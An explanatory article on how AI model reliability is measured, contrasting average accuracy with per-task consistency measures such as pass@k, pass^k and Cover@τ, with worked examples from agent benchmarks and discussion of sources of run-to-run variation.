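# Per-Task Consistency and Average Accuracy as Measures of AI Model Reliability

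## Average accuracy and the success rate on each task

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for testing AI models, together with a method for checking the results. Leaderboards and product announcements usually give an average, the share of the problems that a model got right. In late November 2026, for example, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, a results page from a company that tests models independently, showed Kimi K3.1 Pro in first place at 67.2%, with Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%.

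The same average can come from different success rates on individual problems. A model scores 50% if it always solves half the problems and never solves the other half, or if it has a 50% chance of solving each one. These two models differ greatly in how far a user can depend on them. To tell them apart, researchers run a model several times on each problem and examine the results for each one separately.

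### Tasks, runs and checks

A task is one problem in a benchmark. In Terminal-Bench, a model must complete each task by typing commands into a computer. The research group Epoch AI describes a Terminal-Bench task as a folder with an instruction, a Docker environment (a self-contained computer system with its own files and programs) and a test script. The model follows the instruction in the environment, and the test script then checks whether it passed. In SWE-bench Verified, another widely used benchmark, the tasks are real problem reports from Python software projects. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the others. A good check examines the final state of the environment and ignores the model's own account of it. For example, if a flight-booking system reports that it has booked a flight, the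 check is whether the database contains a reservation.

Most systems in these tests are agents. An agent is a model plus a scaffold, a program that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the output to the model. A score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, although people usually attribute it to the model alone.

A run is one independent attempt at a task. Suppose a benchmark has N tasks, the evaluator makes m runs on each, and c_i of the runs on task i succeed. Then

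average accuracy = (1/N) × (c_1/m + c_2/m + … + c_N/m).

Researchers call this quantity pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) points out that most papers on agents set m to one, meaning they run the agent once per task and report the fraction of tasks it passed.

The science edition of Terminal-Bench has 70 tasks, and its developers ran each model three times on every task, for a total of 210 runs per model. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 63 runs, or 30.0%. The same score could come from solving 21 tasks all three times and the other 49 never, or from solving 63 tasks once each and the other seven never.

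### Why the same model succeeds once and fails the next time

Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T).

T is the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities when it is high and sharpens them when it is low. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

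In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give an invented example of a customer-service agent that faces a refund dispute and has four possible next moves. At temperature 1, the probabilities are 0.637 for looking up the order, 0.202 for passing the case to a human, 0.142 for asking a question and 0.019 for refusing, so about one run in five goes to a human at once. The probability of looking up the order rises to 0.869 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at temperature 2. A different random draw may only change a chatbot's wording, but it can change an agent's action, which changes what the agent sees next and everything after that.

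The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, whose output depends entirely on its starting value, so an engineer who fixes that value and every other condition can replay a run exactly. In practice, runs still differ at temperature zero, a simpler setting at which the software always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one. Bjarnason and colleagues give an example from SWE-bench Verified in which Qwen3-32B, at temperature zero, had to change how part of the Django web framework steps through pages. Two runs were identical for 93 tokens. At token 94, the model began to write in one run that it would search for a particular class, and in the other that it would check the source code. In one run it then searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the other it searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

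The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order in which they add them affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. Differences inside a language model are far smaller, but they can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. On one hardware set-up, the most likely tokens were "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%; on another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. They tested models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups that differed only in the type of graphics processor, the number of processors and the batch size, which is how many requests the machine handles together. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage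 points across the set-ups. The standard deviation fell to zero when the model used 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones.

Researchers disagree about what changes the order of addition on an ordinary server. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to how the processor schedules parallel calculations. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) quotes their explanation and rejects it as incomplete, since repeating the same calculation on the same processor a thousand times gives the same answer every time. It argues that the order depends on other people's traffic, because a busy server groups requests into larger batches and the batch size determines the order of the additions. The experiment behind this is persuasive. The company asked one model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman and got 80 different texts. All 1,000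 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts were the same. The results of Yuan and colleagues also fit this explanation, since batch size was one of the things they varied.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how rounding affects token probabilities and found the effect negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding therefore has little effect where one continuation is overwhelmingly likely.

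With many recent models, outside evaluators cannot set the temperature to zero to reduce variation between runs. According to Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, documentation for a web programming framework, the newest Claude models and OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 on reject requests that set the temperature, while Gemini silently ignores the setting. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, also lists the sampling settings as removed from Claude Opus 4.7.

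The model's environment also varies. Web pages change, databases get new entries and connections time out. In tests of customer-service agents, a second language model often plays the customer, and its replies vary for all the reasons above. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that computing resources also affect scores. Its engineers ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same scaffold and tasks but six different resource allowances, and the score rose by 6 percentage points from the smallest allowance to the largest. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of standard tools, and under a tight limit the machine ran out of memory before they had written any of the solution. The engineers also saw pass rates shift with the time of day, though they did not measure the effect.

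Some of these influences, such as a random draw, scatter runs around a stable success rate. Others, such as a smaller memory limit or slow decay of the benchmark, change the rate itself. Buchanan, Linderman and Re note in *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) that environments drift after release as the outside software they rely on changes. Temperature can affect both the scatter and the rate. When Bjarnason and colleagues set it to zero for the coding model DeepSWE-preview on a minimal scaffold, average accuracy fell from 31.4% to 20.4%, and the spread between repeated scores did not shrink.

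Their study covered three models on two scaffolds at two temperatures, with each combination run ten times on each of 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten benchmark scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Most of the variation on individual tasks doesn't show up in these scores, because a task that flips from fail to pass cancels one that flips the other way. Even if the result on every task were an independent coin toss, the score would have a standard deviation of only about 2.2 points.

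### The success rate on a single task

The flips are visible only when looking at each task separately. The per-task success rate, p, is the probability that a run on a given task succeeds. It can't be observed directly, so it is estimated as the number of successes divided by the number of runs. For example, seven successes in ten runs give an estimate of 0.7. Average accuracy is the mean of these rates over all the tasks.

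The estimated success rate is imprecise when there are few runs. A single run can only give 0 or 1. If a model solves a task half the time, three runs will all agree a quarter of the time, and the task will look like one that the model always or never solves. With five runs this happens once in 16 times, and with ten runs once in 512. The mistake is more likely when the true rate is close to 0 or 1. For example, a model that solves a task 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all five of five runs. Terminal-Bench treats a task as too easy to keep when the latest generation of models all solve it five times out of five, which is stronger evidence than five passes by one model.

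A success rate of zero needs careful interpretation because the task itself may be faulty. According to Anthropic's guide to evaluations, when a leading model fails a task in all of many runs, the task is usually broken. For example, its test may expect a file in a place the instruction never mentions. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After repairs, the scores of the 19 agents they compared rose by up to 12 percentage points, though the ranking hardly changed.

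### Three models that score 50%

Take a benchmark of ten tasks and three imaginary models whose success rates on every task are known exactly.

| Task | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
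| **Average accuracy** | **50%** | **50%** | **50%** |

Model A succeeds half the time on each of ten tasks. Model B always solves five of them and never solves the other five. Model C always solves three, never solves another three, and succeeds half the time on the remaining four.

A single pass through the benchmark, with one run per task, may not distinguish Model A from Model B. Model B gets exactly five tasks right on every pass. Model A can get anywhere from none to ten right, and about a quarter of the time it also gets exactly five. When that happens, only a second pass is likely to show the difference, because Model B will solve the same five tasks again while Model A will probably solve a different set. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) states more generally that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably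 on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. Measures such as pass@k, which counts tasks solved at least once in k runs, and pass^k, which counts tasks solved in all k runs, are designed to show this difference.

Real models show the same patterns, though less clearly. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in commercial web applications, includes an expense-reimbursement task with partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1. Doubao scored 0.10 on all three of its runs, which suggests that it failed in the same way each time. Claude Opus and Qwen would look equal if judged only by their best runs, which both scored 0.80, but Qwen scored lower on its others.

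### What "reliable" can mean

People who call a model reliable, or complain that it is not, may have any of three questions in mind.

One is the model's breadth, which is the number of different tasks it solves at least some of the time. Model A has the greatest breadth of the three because it can solve every task, and Model B has the least.

Another question is whether a model that can solve a task solves it on every run, which is called its solve consistency. The order reverses here, because Model B never fails a task it can do, while Model A fails half the time on every task. A company that wants a system to process the same kind of refund a thousand times a day will probably care more about consistency than breadth.

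The remaining question is whether the model will solve untested tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of uncertainty. Within-task noise, which Wang calls prediction noise, arises because a model gives different answers to the same question. Between-task variation, or data noise, arises because another sample of questions would have been easier or harder. Running the model more times on the same tasks averages out the within-task noise but doesn't reduce the between-task variation. Only within-task noise matters in Wang's example of a driving theory test with public questions, because a candidate needs to know only those questions. Most benchmarks, however, are samples from a larger set of possible tasks. A developer who reads a score on 500 old bug reports wants to know whether the model will fix next week's bug, which may be a reworded version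 of one of the 500 or unlike any of them.

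## Solved at least once, solved every time: the measures and how they relate

Breadth and solve consistency both concern tasks that a model has already attempted, so an evaluator can measure them with the same repeated runs that give average accuracy. Researchers mainly use five measures, which all start from the model's success rate p on each task. The measures differ in how much a task with a given p adds to the score.

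pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs on a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. One run fails with probability 1 − p, so k independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the task adds 1 − (1 − p)^k. pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k runs succeed, so the task adds p^k. When k is 1, both equal average accuracy. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, unless the model always or never solves each task.

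Cover@τ is the share of tasks whose success rate is at least a threshold τ, such as 0.8. G-Pass@k is the probability that at least a share τ of k runs succeed. With k = 16 and τ = 0.75, at least 12 runs must succeed. In majority voting, the evaluator collects k answers to a question and grades only the most common one. A stricter version requires more than half of the answers to be correct. Voting suits questions with short answers, because long answers such as programs rarely match word for word.

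| Measure | Condition | Value for a task with p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| pass@4 | at least one of four runs succeeds | 0.992 |
| G-Pass@4 with τ = 0.5 | at least two of four runs succeed | 0.916 |
| Strict majority of five | at least three of five runs succeed | 0.837 |
| pass^4 | all four runs succeed | 0.240 |
| Cover@0.5 | p is at least 0.5 | 1 |
| Cover@0.8 | p is at least 0.8 | 0 |

G-Pass@k includes several of the other measures as special cases. It is pass@k when τ is so low that one success is enough, and pass^k when τ = 1. As k grows, it approaches Cover@τ because the share of successful runs converges to p. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) equates the strict majority vote with Cover@0.5, which is true only for large k. It also points out that voting by most common answer has no fixed threshold. A correct answer that appears in 30% of runs wins if the wrong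 answers are scattered, but loses if 40% of runs give the same wrong answer.

### Where the measures came from

pass@k comes from research on writing code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, credit it to Kulal and colleagues, who in 2019 generated k programs per problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed its tests. Chen's team at OpenAI used it to test Codex, an early coding model, on 164 hand-written programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. For three sample problems, its success rates were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is practically 100% on the first two and 39% on the third.

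A high pass@k is useful only if someone can pick out the attempt that worked. With 100 attempts per problem, a version of Codex with extra training wrote at least one correct program for 77.5% of the problems. When Chen and colleagues submitted only the program with the highest average token probability, it was correct for 44.5% of the problems, not far above the 37.7% for a single attempt.

In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k for customer service, where an agent has one chance with each customer. In their tests, GPT-4o handled returns, exchanges and cancellations for simulated shoppers. Its average accuracy on the 115 retail tasks was about 61%, and its pass^8 was just under 25%. They took this as evidence of inconsistency, which it is, but the pass^8 figure also shows that GPT-4o's success rate varied widely between tasks. If it had succeeded 61% of the time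 on every task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so it must have solved many of the tasks nearly every time.

OpenAI used the same idea in marketing later that year. Metz (2024), in *OpenAI just added a new Pro subscription for ChatGPT*, reported that the company launched a higher-priced plan on December 5. The plan included o1 pro mode, a version of the o1 model that used more computing power on each question. To show its advantage, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* counted a question as solved only if the model answered it correctly in all four attempts. *Higher Reasoning*, a report from DeepLearning.AI, gives the results for competition mathematics. The o1 model scored 78% on single attempts and 67% under the stricter rule, while o1 pro mode scored 86% and 80%. The stricter rule therefore widened the gap between the two models from 8 points to 13.

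G-Pass@k also dates from December 2024. In *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran models 48 times on each problem in a set of competition mathematics and reported results for k = 16. Qwen2.5-72B led Mistral Large by 47.3% to 39.4% when half of the 16 runs had to be correct, but Mistral Large led by 32.9% to 29.0% when all 16 did. The models are now outdated, but the result is an early example of a ranking that depends on how much consistency the evaluator requires. Dragoi and colleagues proposed Cover@τ in 2025 to study whether training widens the range of problems a model can solve.

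### Estimating the measures from a limited number of runs

If c of n runs on a task succeed, the obvious estimate of pass^k replaces p with c/n to give (c/n)^k, which is too high on average. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), an online explainer, uses this formula. For example, if a task has a true success rate of 0.5, its pass^2 is 0.25. In two runs, the chances of zero, one and two successes are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The formula gives 0, 0.25 and 1 in these cases, and the average weighted by their probabilities is 0.375.

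The error arises because (c/n)^k allows the same run to count more than once. With one success in two runs, it gives a 25% chance of picking the successful run twice, although the evaluator saw it happen only once. The remedy is to pick k different runs from the n and ask how often all of them succeeded. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, with C(a, b) = 0 when b is larger than a, the estimates for one task are

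pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

For a task that a model solved in c of n attempts, G-Pass@k is the probability that at least a fraction τ of k attempts, drawn at random without replacement from those n, are correct. It equals the sum of C(c, j) × C(n − c, k − j) / C(n, k) over all j from τk (rounded up) to k, where j is the number of correct attempts among the k drawn.

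In the two-run example, the second formula gives 0, 0 and 1, which average to the correct value of 0.25 when weighted by their probabilities. Substituting c/n errs in the other direction for pass@2, giving an average of 0.625, while the first formula gives the true value of 0.75. Chen and colleagues introduced the first formula in 2021 because running exactly k attempts gave noisy results. They generated 200 programs per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

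The difference is small when n is much larger than k. In the explainer's example, with 70 successes in 100 runs and k = 3, the shortcut gives 34.3% and the unbiased formula gives 33.9%. With seven successes in ten runs, the shortcut still gives 34.3%, but the unbiased formula gives 29.2%. Many evaluations have even fewer runs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) used six runs per question to estimate pass@4 and pass^4 on problems that most people find easy. With one failure in six runs, the unbiased formula gives a pass^4 of 33%, while the shortcut gives 48%.

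For Cover@τ, the usual estimate is the share of tasks for which c/n is at least τ.

pass^k has to be calculated for each task and then averaged across tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn that raising the overall average accuracy to the power k generally gives a different quantity. That method would give any model with 50% average accuracy a pass^4 of 0.5^4, or 6.25%, however its successes were spread over the tasks.

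An evaluator must also decide what counts as a failure. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran agents 20 times on each office task and counted connection errors and other system faults as failures. That makes sense for a customer, who doesn't care why the work wasn't done. But even rare faults greatly lower a score that requires every run to succeed. If 1% of runs hit such a fault, an otherwise perfect agent has a pass^20 of only 82%.

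### How the measures follow from one curve

All these scores can be read off a single graph of Cover@τ against τ. Consider one task with success rate p. It meets every threshold from 0 up to p and none above, so its own curve is 1 as far as p and 0 after that. The area under it is p. Averaging over all tasks gives the first link:

average accuracy = ∫₀¹ Cover@τ dτ.

The same reasoning works for pass@k. A task adds 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is 0 when p is 0 and grows at the rate k(1 − τ)^(k−1) as the success rate passes through τ. Adding up that growth from 0 to p gives

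1 − (1 − p)^k = ∫₀^p k(1 − τ)^(k−1) dτ.

The thresholds from 0 to p are exactly those that the task meets. Averaging over tasks therefore puts Cover@τ inside the integral:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) Cover@τ dτ.

Dragoi and colleagues prove this result. For pass^k a task adds p^k, which grows at the rate kτ^(k−1), and the same steps give

pass^k = ∫₀¹ kτ^(k−1) Cover@τ dτ.

In both formulas the weights add up to 1, so pass@k and pass^k are weighted averages of the Cover@τ curve. pass@4 puts 59% of its weight on thresholds below 0.2, and pass^4 puts 59% on thresholds above 0.8. For pass@100, more than 99% of the weight lies below 0.05, so it depends almost entirely on how many tasks the model can solve at least occasionally.

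A model whose curve is never below another model's is therefore at least as good on pass@k and pass^k for every k. Two models with the same average accuracy have equal areas under their curves, so their curves either coincide or cross. The three imaginary models with 50% average accuracy have curves that cross. Model A succeeds half the time on every task, Model B always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, and Model C is in between.

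| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover@τ for τ above 0 and up to 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 70% |
| Cover@τ for τ above 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 30% |
| Average accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| pass@4 | 93.75% | 50% | 67.5% |
| pass^4 | 6.25% | 50% | 32.5% |

For Model C, the three tasks it always solves add 1 each to pass^4, and the four uncertain ones add 0.5^4 = 0.0625 each. The total is 3.25 out of ten, or 32.5%. The weighted average of Model C's curve is also 32.5%. The curve is at 70% below 0.5, where 6.25% of the pass^4 weight lies, and at 30% above 0.5, where the other 93.75% lies.

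### What the scores reveal about the spread of success rates

Pass^k is the average of p^k over tasks, which statisticians call the k-th moment of the success rates. The first moment is average accuracy. The variance of the rates, which measures how widely they are spread, equals the second moment, pass^2, minus the square of average accuracy. Model A's variance is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, because all its rates are the same. Model B's is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, the largest possible variance for an average accuracy of 0.5.

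pass@2 contains the same information. A task adds 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p² to it, so averaging over tasks gives pass@2 = 2 × pass@1 − pass^2, or

pass^2 = 2 × pass@1 − pass@2.

Anyone who knows a model's average accuracy and pass@2 can therefore calculate its pass^2. Expanding (1 − p)^k in the same way shows that pass@k for any k can be calculated from the first k moments of the distribution of success rates, so the complete pass@k and pass^k curves contain the same information. By a classical result about moments on a bounded interval, either complete curve determines the whole distribution, but not which tasks have which rates.

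A few points on the curve determine much less. A hypothetical Model D solves half of its tasks 88.7% of the time and the other half 11.3% of the time. Its average accuracy is 50%, its pass^2 is 40% and its pass^3 is 35%, all the same as Model C's. With three runs per task, both models would on average succeed three times on 35% of tasks, twice on 15%, once on 15% and never on 35%. Yet Model C has no chance of solving 30% of the tasks, while Model D has some chance on every task. Even a benchmark with thousands of tasks in the same proportions would not distinguish the two models with three runs per task. A fourth run would begin to, since pass^4 is 32.5% for Model C and 31.0% for Model D.

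Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that when a benchmark samples tasks at random and runs each one n times, the success counts determine the first n moments of the distribution of per-task success rates and, except in special cases, nothing more. Adding tasks makes the estimates of those moments more precise but doesn't reveal higher moments. This matters when researchers extrapolate from a few runs per task to a very large number.

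Singh and Singh took public records of 10,000 runs per problem and calculated what an evaluator with only 16 runs per problem could have inferred. On one set of mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B fails 1,000 times in a row on 6.7% of problems on average. The 16-run data would fit any figure from 0.09% to 16.8%, even with sampling error removed. With 64 runs per problem, the range shrinks to 6.6–6.8%. On another data set, 16 runs were enough to narrow the range to 0.2–0.5%, so the uncertainty depends heavily on how the success rates are distributed.

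### A reversal in Bank-World

Recent models also rank differently depending on the measure. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four of them on banking work at two simulated banks, with eight runs per model on each of 50 tasks. In 25 tasks, the agent works alone on a single assignment. In the other 25, it works with a simulated bank employee who supplies information, approves payments and changes instructions during the task. A run passes only if it meets every applicable requirement. The results for the single assignments were as follows.

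| Model | Average accuracy | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all eight times | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.0% | 20 | 8 | 35.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.0% | 17 | 6 | 27.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 19 | 0 | 12.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 34.0% | 20 | 1 | 6.0% |

Gemini solved two more tasks than Opus at least once, but it solved no task every time, while Opus solved six every time. Their averages are too close to rank with confidence, since the 95% intervals run from 25.5% to 52.0% for Gemini and from 26.5% to 58.0% for Opus. Gemini moves ahead when a second attempt is allowed, since the identity for pass^2 gives a pass@2 of 52.6% for Gemini and 51.3% for Opus.

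The published scores determine how many tasks each model solved once, twice and so on. Gemini passed 77 of 200 runs, solved 19 tasks at least once and none every time, and had a pass^2 of 24.43% and a pass^4 of 12.91%. Only one set of counts fits these figures, and the same is true for Opus.

| Successes in eight runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
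| Gemini: number of tasks | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Opus: number of tasks | 8 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

These counts make the contrast look much smaller. Gemini failed only once on six of its tasks. At a threshold of 0.8, which allows one failure in eight, six tasks qualify for Gemini and seven for Opus. The difference between zero and six is real, and a bank might care about one wrong payment in eight, but the difference comes from single failures on a few tasks.

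Grading errors could produce some of those failures. GPT-6.1 Sol judged the parts of each run that a program could not check, and Opus then graded the same runs. For single-assignment runs, the two agreed 97.8% of the time on whether the run had fully passed. If their disagreements were spread at random, about one in six sets of eight runs would contain at least one disputed verdict, which is enough to turn a perfect record into seven out of eight.

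On the tasks with a simulated employee, Gemini and Grok each passed 73 of 200 runs, an average of 36.5%. Grok solved 22 tasks at least once and Gemini solved 19, but Grok's pass^4 was 3.1% and Gemini's was 10.2%. If Grok's success rate had been the same on all 25 tasks, its pass^4 would have been 1.8%, so its results resemble those of Model A.

Grok passed four of eight runs on one of these tasks, in which it had to settle the sale of a truck. The sale left $10,105.91 to divide between the customer's payroll and a loan, but the customer had not said how much to keep for payroll. In one successful run, Grok asked, waited for the answer and divided the money correctly. In a failed run, it noted that it had no figure, put the whole amount in the customer's operating account and offered to change it later.

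### Lucky guesses, changing conditions and too few runs

When k is large, a high pass@k may reflect guessing. Dragoi and colleagues examined a set of probability problems whose test answers took only 30 different values. A model without special training solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts each. A program that picked one of the 30 answers at random would reach a pass@100 of 97%, but its Cover@0.05 would be zero, because its 3.3% success rate on each problem is below the 5% threshold. Guessing is a much smaller concern for tasks such as programming, where a random attempt has almost no chance of passing the tests, so a success rate of 0.5% on a coding problem probably reflects some ability.

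pass^k has a different weakness when people use it as a forecast. Rupawalla notes that it gives the chance of k new successes only if the runs are independent and the conditions stay fixed. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on a task when a website is working normally and 10% of the time when it is slow, and each condition holds half the time. Four runs in quick succession would all succeed 33% of the time. Four runs on widely separated days would all succeed only 6.25% of the time. An evaluator who finished all the runs in one afternoon would measure something close to the first figure, while a customer who used the agent once a week would experience the second.

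Changing the prompt, the time limit or the scoring program also changes p, as Singh and Singh point out. The links between the measures therefore hold only when all of them come from runs under the same settings, which is not always the case in practice. For one small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a higher temperature makes the attempts more varied and so more likely to include a correct one. A pass@1 and a pass@100 measured at those two temperatures describe different sets of success rates, so combining them in the formulas would give a meaningless result.

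Threshold measures are unreliable when each task is run only a few times. Suppose an evaluator estimates Cover@0.8 by running each task five times and counting those with at least four successes. A task with a true success rate of 0.7 would be wrongly counted 53% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.85 would be wrongly excluded 16% of the time. With 50 runs, the task at 0.7 would be wrongly counted only about 8% of the time. The strictest threshold, Cover@1, is the most misleading, because the share of tasks solved in all n runs estimates pass^n instead. That share tends to fall as the evaluator adds runs, even if the model doesn't change. In Bank-World, "solved every time" means solved in all eight runs, and some of those tasks would probably fail at least once in 20 runs.

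One way to show this uncertainty is to report a range of plausible success rates. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar et al., 2025) recommends a Bayesian method, which starts from an assumption about how likely each value of p is and updates it with the observed runs. In simulations and on competition mathematics, the method's rankings of models stabilized after fewer runs than rankings by pass@k. If every success rate is assumed equally likely at the start, eight successes in eight runs give an average estimate of 90% and a 95% range from 66% to 99.7%. That range is too wide for a company that wants to know whether an agent will process the same refund 100 times without a mistake, because the chance could be anywhere from practically zero to about 75%.

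## When the average is enough and when it is not

If every job were a new task, picked at random and tried once, average accuracy would equal the chance of success and these extra measures would be unnecessary. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) ranks agents by pass@1 on 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law because pass@1 is the probability that an agent passes a task picked at random from the benchmark and run once.

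Average accuracy is enough to predict how many jobs will succeed when each job is picked independently from a very large pool. Each job then succeeds with a probability equal to average accuracy, even if success rates vary within the pool, because the random choice of task already averages over them. Suppose Model A succeeds half the time on every task, while Model B always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. If a company gives either model 100 such jobs, it can expect 50 successes with a standard deviation of 5. The company could not tell from the passes and failures which model it was using, however many jobs it ran.

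Rankings by average accuracy and by consistency also agree in some real tests. Vidgen and colleagues ran eight agents eight times on each task, and the agents ranked in almost the same order by pass^8 as by pass@1. The only change was that GPT-5 went from 0.1 points behind Gemini 3 Pro to 1.2 points ahead. The order changed more under pass@8, where GPT-5.2 overtook Gemini 3 Flash for first place.

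The objection holds only if tasks arrive in the same proportions as in the benchmark, no task is repeated, the model gets one attempt at each, and the user can't choose which tasks to give it.

### Models A and B in use

The two models come apart when some of these assumptions fail.

| Situation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One random task succeeds | 50% | 50% |
| Five different random tasks all succeed | 3.1% | 3.1% |
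| One random task succeeds five times in a row | 3.1% | 50% |
| One random task succeeds within five tries, with a perfect checker | 96.9% | 50% |
| A task that worked last time works again | 50% | 100% |

With five different tasks, Model A has to win five coin tosses, and Model B needs all five tasks to come from the half it can solve. Both chances are 0.5^5, or 3.1%. (This assumes a large pool. With only ten tasks and no repeats, Model B would have to get exactly its five solvable ones, a chance of 1 in 252.)

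When the same task comes up five times, both models average 2.5 successes, but Model B either succeeds all five times or fails all five, depending on the task. Repetition alone therefore doesn't make consistency valuable, but consistency does become valuable when one failure spoils the whole series, or when the user can learn from the results and stop using the model where it fails.

Retries favor Model A. If a perfect checker identifies correct answers, Model A fails only when all five tries are wrong, while Model B gains nothing from a second try.

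A user who can learn does better with Model B. One trial of each task shows which half it can do, and from then on the user can avoid failures entirely. With Model A, a success says nothing about the next attempt. For models in between, the gain follows from the measures already defined. If a user tries every task once and keeps only those that worked, the success rate on the next attempt is

pass^2 / pass@1,

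because pass^2 is the chance that a random task succeeds twice and pass@1 the chance that it succeeds the first time. In Bank-World, the benchmark of simulated banking work, this gives 78% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 63% for Gemini 4 Argon on the single assignments, although their averages were 42.0% and 38.5%.

A change in the mix of tasks also affects only Model B's average. If 80% of a company's jobs belong to the half that Model B can solve, Model B will succeed on 80% of them, and Model A will still succeed on 50%. The right figure here is still an average, but weighted by how often each task comes up. To calculate it, the company needs the success rate on each task.

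Real models can differ almost as much as these imaginary ones. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 had similar average accuracies, 58.3% and 57.4%, on 507 office tasks with 20 runs each. GPT-6 Astra passed all 20 runs on 231 tasks and failed all 20 on 147. Kimi-K3 passed all 20 on 68 tasks and failed all 20 on 31. A company that wanted to automate a fixed list of routine requests would probably prefer GPT-6 Astra, and one that could easily check results and try again would prefer Kimi-K3.

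### Why "one attempt" is not an argument for pass^k

Evaluators often defend pass^k by arguing that an agent in real use gets only one attempt. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes success in all three runs of a simulated workday because an agent has one workday to get right, "not the best of three". *AssetOpsBench* (2025), an industrial maintenance benchmark, adopts pass^k partly because retries are impractical in industry.

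Taken literally, this argument counts against pass@k and supports pass@1. An agent with a success rate of 0.7 on a task has a 70% chance of getting its one workday right and a 34% chance, its pass^3, of getting three such workdays right. Evaluators who use pass^k often rely on pass@1 as well. *AssetOpsBench* reports single-attempt success by default, and Yao and colleagues, who introduced pass^k, made pass@1 their main figure for comparing agents.

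pass^k needs two further premises: the same task comes back, and a single failure spoils the series. Yao and colleagues supply the first. They want an airline's agent to treat different customers with the same request consistently, over millions of conversations. That doesn't establish the second premise. If 1,000 customers ask for the same refund and the agent gets 90% of them right, about 100 customers have a problem, and the airline's loss is roughly 100 times the cost of one mistake. The chance that all 1,000 succeed is practically zero, but this adds nothing to the airline's estimate of its losses. It would matter to a business customer who sends the same payment every week and will close the account after one error.

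A more widely useful reason to care about consistency is that a company can decide task by task what to automate. Suppose a correct result is worth v and a wrong one costs L. Automating a task pays if p × v is greater than (1 − p) × L, which means that

p > L / (L + v).

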